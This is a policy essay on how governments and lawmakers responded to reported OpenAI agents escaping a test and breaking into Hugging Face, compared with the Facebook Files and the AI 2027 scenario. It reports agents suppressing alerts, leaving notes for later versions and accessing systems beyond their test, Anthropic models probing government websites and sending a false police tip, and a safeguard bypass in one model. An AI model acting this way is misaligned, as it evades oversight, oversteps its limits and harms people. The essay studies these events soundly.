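All 15 signatories of the August letter were Republicans, according to MLex's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. They listed 11 categories of records for OpenAI to preserve, including complaints about safeguards and any notes that agents had left for later versions. They also told OpenAI to make sure no employee suffered for whistleblowing. The letter mentions a "review" by their offices, so it marks the start of a formal inquiry, but at that point OpenAI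 did not have to hand over the records.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* found that six of the subpoena's 16 requests repeated the August letter almost word for word. One request cited Reuters and sought material on the agents' notes. The insiders who talked to Reuters therefore directly influenced what a state demanded, much as investigators learned from Haugen's documents what to ask Meta for.

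The states also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The list could lead investigators to the best witnesses. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director, was valuable to the states suing Meta because he had warned executives himself. But the list could also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing, even though the states demanded that OpenAI protect them.

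None of the 16 requests mentions anyone in Alabama, which gives OpenAI grounds to contest the subpoena. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expects Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states. He says attorneys general are becoming the de facto regulators of AI because there is no federal law on it.

California went furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal theory that New Mexico also used against Meta. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct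 he calls risky.

The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove. Hugging Face reported no effect on customers beyond the five datasets, so California has to rely mainly on the risk of future harm. The deception claim seems stronger because a court can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its records, as the states did with Meta's statements about Instagram. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while missing signs that agents were getting out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

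The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (2 × 80 × $2,500), a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every user separately, and something similar probably happened in New Mexico's case against Meta. Still, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

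OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. There is some truth in this. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says that in October models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic tried to get into government websites, and that one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. But other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's own assurances accurate.

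California sued four months after the first disclosure, while the multistate coalition took more than two years to sue Meta after the first Facebook Files article. The break-in was easier to act on because OpenAI had admitted it, and nobody had to prove how an app had affected teenagers' mental health.

Some of California's evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's October report on agents that suppressed alerts and its later research paper, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other AI companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish such research, since it could be used against them. Meta's lawyers closely monitored studies of teenagers for much the same reason.

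### Hawley's letter and the FTC's subpoenas

Senator Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management as well as the one on crime that he used to question Meta about chatbots. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for a wide range of documents. As with Meta, he sent a letter rather than a subpoena.

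Hawley said he opened his probe because of OpenAI's own report of 26 August. He called the way the company ran the test "reckless", complained that it had redacted important details, and argued that the outside evaluators had seen too little. He also cited public warnings that week from Anthropic researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

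In 2025 Hawley opened his inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules the day after Reuters published them. This time he waited 55 days after the first disclosure and 14 days after OpenAI's report. He wrote to Meta in August too, so the Senate's summer break doesn't explain the difference. The break-in may have been harder to understand than a rule that let chatbots flirt with children. The researchers' warnings probably also helped persuade him, though they were opinions given openly, not leaked evidence.

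Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the FTC's inquiry into AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry, although it probably changed the agency's questions. On 15 October, Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News obtained confirmation for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

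The FTC's subpoenas covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget. The agency also reportedly plans to question the two companies' top executives. Its interest in marketing suggests a deception case like California's, but neither company appears to be under an earlier FTC order like the one that let the agency fine Facebook in 2019. If the agency succeeds, the most likely result is therefore a first order, and Facebook's fine came seven years after its first order.

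By 14 October, eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI. Their complaints were about ChatGPT's effects on children and the dangerous advice it allegedly gives, so they belong with the earlier chatbot cases and have little to do with the escaped agents.

### The White House accord and responses abroad

AI companies asked for restraint in September, and the White House refused to impose it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying "We can't pause" because China would not. Within days Trump also dismissed guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

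In AI 2027, the company's executives make the argument about China to a frightened White House that needs persuading. In reality, the administration made that argument itself before anyone had proposed putting officials inside an AI company.

The companies may not have meant all of it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. But OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen one of the state's safety laws, according to The Next Web. A president who wanted to avoid new rules did not need to settle whether the companies were sincere.

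On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord counts as attention, step one, because the government applied no authority. The auditor and safety committee resemble step five, but the committee belongs to the company and the government has no vote on it. The accord might still acquire some legal weight, because an attorney general could sue a company for deception if it publicly promised an audit and then avoided it.

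The disclosures probably helped bring about the accord. Trump signed it four days after the press reported OpenAI's second pause and one day after the Journal's story on GPT-6.1 Astra. But the companies had already asked for common rules, and the accord's terms placed little burden on the signatories. On the day he signed it, Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's new AI task force, apparently the same body. Engadget thought the task force was more concerned with keeping American companies ahead than with regulating them. Nothing public suggests it can approve or block a model.

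Governments outside the United States asked questions but went no further. Australia held a hearing, and the EU sent requests for information. Australia had a particular interest because California's complaint lists Australian government websites as involved in the incidents. The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents of this kind, but only from August 2027, according to The Next Web.

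### Congress after the midterm elections

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security powers closer to step five than any other American bill described here. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

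The bill's text doesn't fit the break-in, though the timing suggests that the break-in prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test, and the main model behind it was unreleased. Lieu and Moran had probably drafted most of the bill before they knew what OpenAI's agents had done, and the news at most hurried its introduction.

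The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the same day, predates the disclosure. It came out of a 269-page draft that they published on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The bill would require the largest AI developers to accept independent audits, report safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

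Its July version would also have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

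The wider reporting duty is the change most likely to have resulted partly from the disclosures, because they showed how much depends on what a company chooses to publish. The provision on state laws seems more likely to have resulted from the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

AI mattered in those elections, though perhaps not because of rogue agents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, but voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many had data centres in mind.

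Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states. Three of those, Iowa, Kansas and Texas, had signed the August letter, which Iowa led. The new officials may continue the inquiry, since California's Democratic attorney general has gone further than any Republican attorney general, but they have not inherited a lawsuit over the escaped agents that would oblige them to.

In November, House members from both parties set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. This is sensible, since the first official accounts of the incident came from the companies involved. But a caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas, so this response stays at step one.

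Committees will have that power, and several incoming Democratic chairs have promised to use it. Their plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, is preparing hearings for a different reason. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots, and all of them eventually produced information that could help someone plan an attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The tests didn't require a whistleblower because the chatbots were publicly available, but testing an unreleased model would have required its developer's help.

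Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before this Congress ends, but the bill is still in committee. The AI measure with the best chance of passing this month would restrict exports of advanced chips to China. It gained support after a scandal over Nvidia's links with China broke on 29 October, three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Its supporters hope to add it to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House support this. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, there was no finished proposal ready and no similar bill to attach one to.

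Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help his bill and perhaps Trahan's. Trahan may have to advance hers without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The president has rejected guardrails and might veto a bill that lacked Republican support. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

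## Reasons an AI leak could move governments faster or slower

In 2026 the Trump administration acted twice against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each time within about a week and with powers it already held. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two new Claude models, and Anthropic took both offline the same day. Facebook faced no comparable action after Haugen's disclosure. Neither case began with a leak to the press, but both are good evidence that the slow response to the Facebook Files may be a poor guide to how quickly governments would act on AI.

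### What a president can do without Congress

In AI 2027, the White House only has to expand a contract, one of several steps a president can take without a new law.

| Power | What it allows | Use on AI companies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Setting conditions for the models the government buys | The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in February 2026 | The company can refuse |
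| Supply chain exclusion | Barring a supplier from defence systems and from contractors' defence work | Anthropic, March 2026 | Does not cover commercial or internal use |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence before foreigners may use a model | Two Claude models, June 2026 | Does not cover American users |
| Defense Production Act | Directing companies to put national defence work first, and demanding information from them | Safety test reports, January 2024 | No clear way to replace managers |
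| Vetting before release | Testing a model for up to 30 days | An executive order of June 2026 | Officially voluntary |

The first Trump administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have General Motors make ventilators during the pandemic. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the order behind that requirement a year later. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials plan to use the act to give OpenBrain its rivals' datacentres, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, which would be a much more aggressive use than any so far.

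### The exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The dates that follow are from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes most of them from a court opinion.

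- On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.
- On 3 March he made the formal determination.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

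The formal exclusion came seven days after the demand. The government had reportedly never before publicly applied this label to an American company.

The courts took much longer and disagreed. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled against him on the first, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

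On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the majority did not require hostile intent. They treated Hegseth's failure to follow the required procedure as a harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

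Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

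If the ruling stands, it would help officials who wanted to act on a leak like OpenBrain's. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A memo from a company's own safety team warning that its model may be deceiving the people who run it would be a far better reason for exclusion. But the exclusion only stops the Pentagon and its contractors from using the product for defence work. OpenBrain could keep using Agent-4 for its own research, which its safety team wants to stop.

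### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, a few days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

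Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, at the administration's request.

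For those 18 days, officials decided who could use two of Anthropic's products. This was much closer to step five, control over the company's decisions, than anything that followed the Facebook Files. It even affected some use inside the company, because it covered foreign employees.

The information came from a business partner with technical expertise, and it reached officials who had the legal power to act on it without a trial. The SEC, which received Haugen's documents, took no visible action. A worried AI researcher might therefore get a faster response by going to the Commerce Department than to the New York Times.

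Trump also signed an executive order that June to set up vetting of new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system de facto licensing. By October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Fast action in the wrong direction

These cases show that the executive can move quickly, but not that it would do so to slow AI down. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its product. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion. They also argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards.

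The June order restricted a dangerous capability, but only briefly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. Officials can both impose and withdraw such an order without giving details.

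Anthropic's refusal also casts doubt on the contract in AI 2027. Changing a contract normally requires the company's agreement, and OpenBrain agrees to a committee that reduces its independence. Anthropic would not accept even one clause about how the Pentagon could use its product. OpenBrain has more reason to agree because it depends on the government for protection against Chinese spies, but its leaders might still have gone to court.

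Congress could also make emergency action slower. In December, Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* described a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that no milder measure would work. Any order to stop training would expire after 45 days. The government could still use export controls, and the court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one in June. At the time of that order, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). But a memo as tentative as the one in AI 2027 would very probably not meet the draft's standard.

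### Harm on a larger scale

The Facebook Files concerned teenagers' mental health, a harm that mostly fell under consumer protection law. A leak about an AI that might help build bioweapons or escape its developers would count as a national security matter, where judges usually give the president more freedom. The D.C. judges resolved ambiguities in the supply chain law in the government's favour for this reason.

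The size of the danger would also make delay harder to defend. A senator can reasonably want another year of research on Instagram, but that is harder to justify when an AI company's own staff believe they may be losing control of a system that improves every week.

An AI leak could move governments more slowly because the larger harm has not happened yet, and governments respond more readily to victims than to forecasts. In September Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* quoted a prediction that, until AI starts killing people, "history would suggest we're not going to do anything". The AI Futures Project seems to share some of this pessimism, since deaths come before the testing law in its 2026 story. The response to OpenAI's escaped agents also supports the prediction. The federal government relied mainly on a voluntary accord, whose signatories have now agreed to hire auditors by the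 end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

### What voters think

American voters were worried about AI well before any leak on the scale of the Facebook Files. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects polling from the autumn of 2026, much of it published by the Democratic pollster David Shor.

- Nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.
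- 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years.
- 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.
- Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollster had reminded them of the risk from China.

The last result is the most relevant to a leak because the tech industry in AI 2027 responds to public anger by pointing to China. Shor's evidence suggests that voters have heard that argument and still want the government to act.

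The Facebook case exposed a weakness in these polls, because most Americans also thought badly of Facebook in 2021 and Congress passed nothing. How much voters care about an issue matters more than which side they take, and AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's list, about level with crime. Voters in AI 2027 care about it far more. The blogger doubts that the full change in opinion would remain after adjusting for how little most voters think about AI.

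Still, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of the autumn, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, as in the whole year before. That is decent evidence that one insider can change what voters pay attention to, even without releasing documents. But other events that month may have contributed, and poll numbers that rise during a burst of news often fall back, as support for regulating technology companies may have done after the Facebook Files.

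People who distrust AI can also come to distrust warnings about it. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, former Republican congressman Kinzinger took Coxon seriously but was suspicious when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a response within days. He thinks frightening predictions attract investors. Altman had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in April, calling fear-based marketing an effective way to justify keeping AI in a few hands. A leaked memo should be more convincing than a chief executive's essay, because the company tried to keep the memo private. But a public used to warnings from AI companies might not notice the difference.

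### Evidence that is hard to read

The Instagram slide about one in three teenage girls was misleading, but anyone could understand it. To follow OpenBrain's memo, readers need to understand what a probe measures and why adding noise to a model should not improve its work. The memo's critics inside the company also argue that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it can do little harm while an older model monitors it in a secure datacentre.

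A short calculation shows how little the red flags might prove. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned. Suppose also that the flags would appear 90% of the time in a misaligned model and 50% of the time in a safe one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of misalignment, once the flags have appeared, as

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

If a safe model set off the flags only 5% of the time, the chance that a flagged model is unsafe would be 67%. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which nobody outside the company could estimate. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company can't estimate it either.

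Government testers might not be able to check a leak's claims quickly, which could slow a government's response. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Checking whether a model is secretly deceiving its developers would be much harder than testing its safeguards.

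But officials do not always wait until they understand the evidence. The Commerce Department acted on the Amazon finding while Anthropic was still disputing it. Complicated evidence probably slows a public debate more than it slows an executive order. The press would also simplify the evidence, as it did in 2021, and the New York Times article in AI 2027 covers bioweapons and jobs, which need no explanation. Simplified coverage could make the response faster but badly aimed, since a government worried about bioweapons might restrict the public's access to a model but not the developer's internal use of it.

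### The race with China

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

The calculation above helps explain why the worry about China is so powerful. Suppose the official now believes there is a 17% chance that the model is misaligned, and that a pause would halve the danger, a gain of about 8 percentage points. If he also believes that a pause would raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 points, and he considers the two outcomes equally bad, he will vote to continue. The leak does not lower his estimate of the China risk. In AI 2027, China joins other countries at summits in demanding a pause, but the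 less worried side of the committee still dismisses a treaty as unlikely.

Vance did not rule out a pause, however. The argument also assumes that an American lead is worth having even if the model is misaligned. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the winner of any race between the two countries would be the AI. Rivalry with China also did not prevent a short pause in June, when the Commerce Department took two of America's best models offline, although critics said this gave Chinese developers valuable time. The rivalry still makes a long pause unlikely.

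### Companies the government needs

Facebook could lose a tenth of its value without much effect on the rest of the economy. That is not true of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in the autumn of 2026 in a scandal over the company's links with China, the stock market fell, and Trump asked Vance to help bring him back.

Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia's board, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. The board reinstated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House in *AI 2027* considers removing a chief executive, but the reported pressure on Nvidia was to keep its own, partly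 to calm investors.

The government also depends on AI for its own work. In a June memo, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The National Security Agency was reportedly using an Anthropic model in April, weeks after the Pentagon had excluded the company. If a leak suggests that a model is unsafe, an official whose agency relies on it has an awkward choice, because shutting it down also stops the agency's work.

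Officials may prefer to deal with the problem privately. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies while legislators criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The following month, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

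Dependence on an AI system can also make officials act, because sabotage matters more to an agency that uses the system. The Pentagon defended excluding Anthropic by arguing that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government also has several suppliers to choose from. Transformer reported in April that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Anthropic's best model at cyberattacks. In the story, OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American rivals that the White House can't easily switch to another company. The real White House could switch in 2026, which makes it easier to treat one company harshly but also means that controlling that company would not control the technology.

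### Criticism of the scenario's politics

Critics of AI 2027 argue that its plot undermines its warning. The race with China drives most of the story, so a reader like Vance may conclude that America must win, when the intended lesson is that a misaligned AI is dangerous whoever builds it. They also say it treats safety and American victory as the same cause, since only an American AI turns out safe. To some, the story reads like a business plan for OpenAI, because the government closes the leading company's American competitors and sells it their computing power. Critics also find the remedy timid, because officials just listen a little more to the safety team.

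Kokotajlo has replied that the government in the story is incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and that he does not think a competent one would behave this way. The AI Futures Project wrote its 2026 version partly to show a better government. In the original, it also notes that it does "not endorse many of the choices made in either branch" and invites critics to write their own versions. Defenders add that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, so winning the race would not have made anybody safe.

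The reply answers the charge that the AI Futures Project is recommending this politics, but it doesn't establish whether the picture is accurate. The events of 2026 support part of it, since the White House preferred partnership to regulation and officials repeated the companies' argument about China. They fit less well with a government captured by the leading company. Hegseth excluded Anthropic when it was one of the strongest developers, and Lutnick's department interrupted its most important product launch. Officials seem to have had their own priorities, and misalignment ranked fairly low among them.

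### Haugen's answer

Haugen argued on WBUR in October 2026 that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of restraining AI (*Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope*). She and Brittany Kaiser, who exposed Cambridge Analytica's practices after working there, are starting an initiative to help future whistleblowers.

Haugen's argument is stronger for AI than it was for social media. Parents could see what Instagram was doing to their children, even if it was hard to prove, but the public cannot see a model that a company uses only internally. California alleges that OpenAI did not report most of its incidents. Legal help also matters. Haugen had lawyers before she went public, but a frightened engineer may not know how to find one.

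Whistleblowers can only disclose what someone has written down, and Meta's researchers described how lawyers limited what they wrote after 2021. Kokotajlo prefers a system that doesn't depend on anyone's courage. According to Common Dreams, he wants a law requiring all AI researchers to post information about training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and rival companies could spot problems as they happen. This would be better than waiting for a leak, but Congress has not passed such a law, and companies would object to showing their methods to competitors.

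Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, supports insiders for a different reason. He argues that there will often be no time to wait for governments, and that companies respond to exposure because they fear losing staff. OpenAI's pauses in August and September, before any official had forced it to stop, fit his argument, though its own security failures explain them at least as well. If he is right, a leak might change an AI company's behavior before it changes the government's, and Haugen's initiative could be useful even if Congress never acts.
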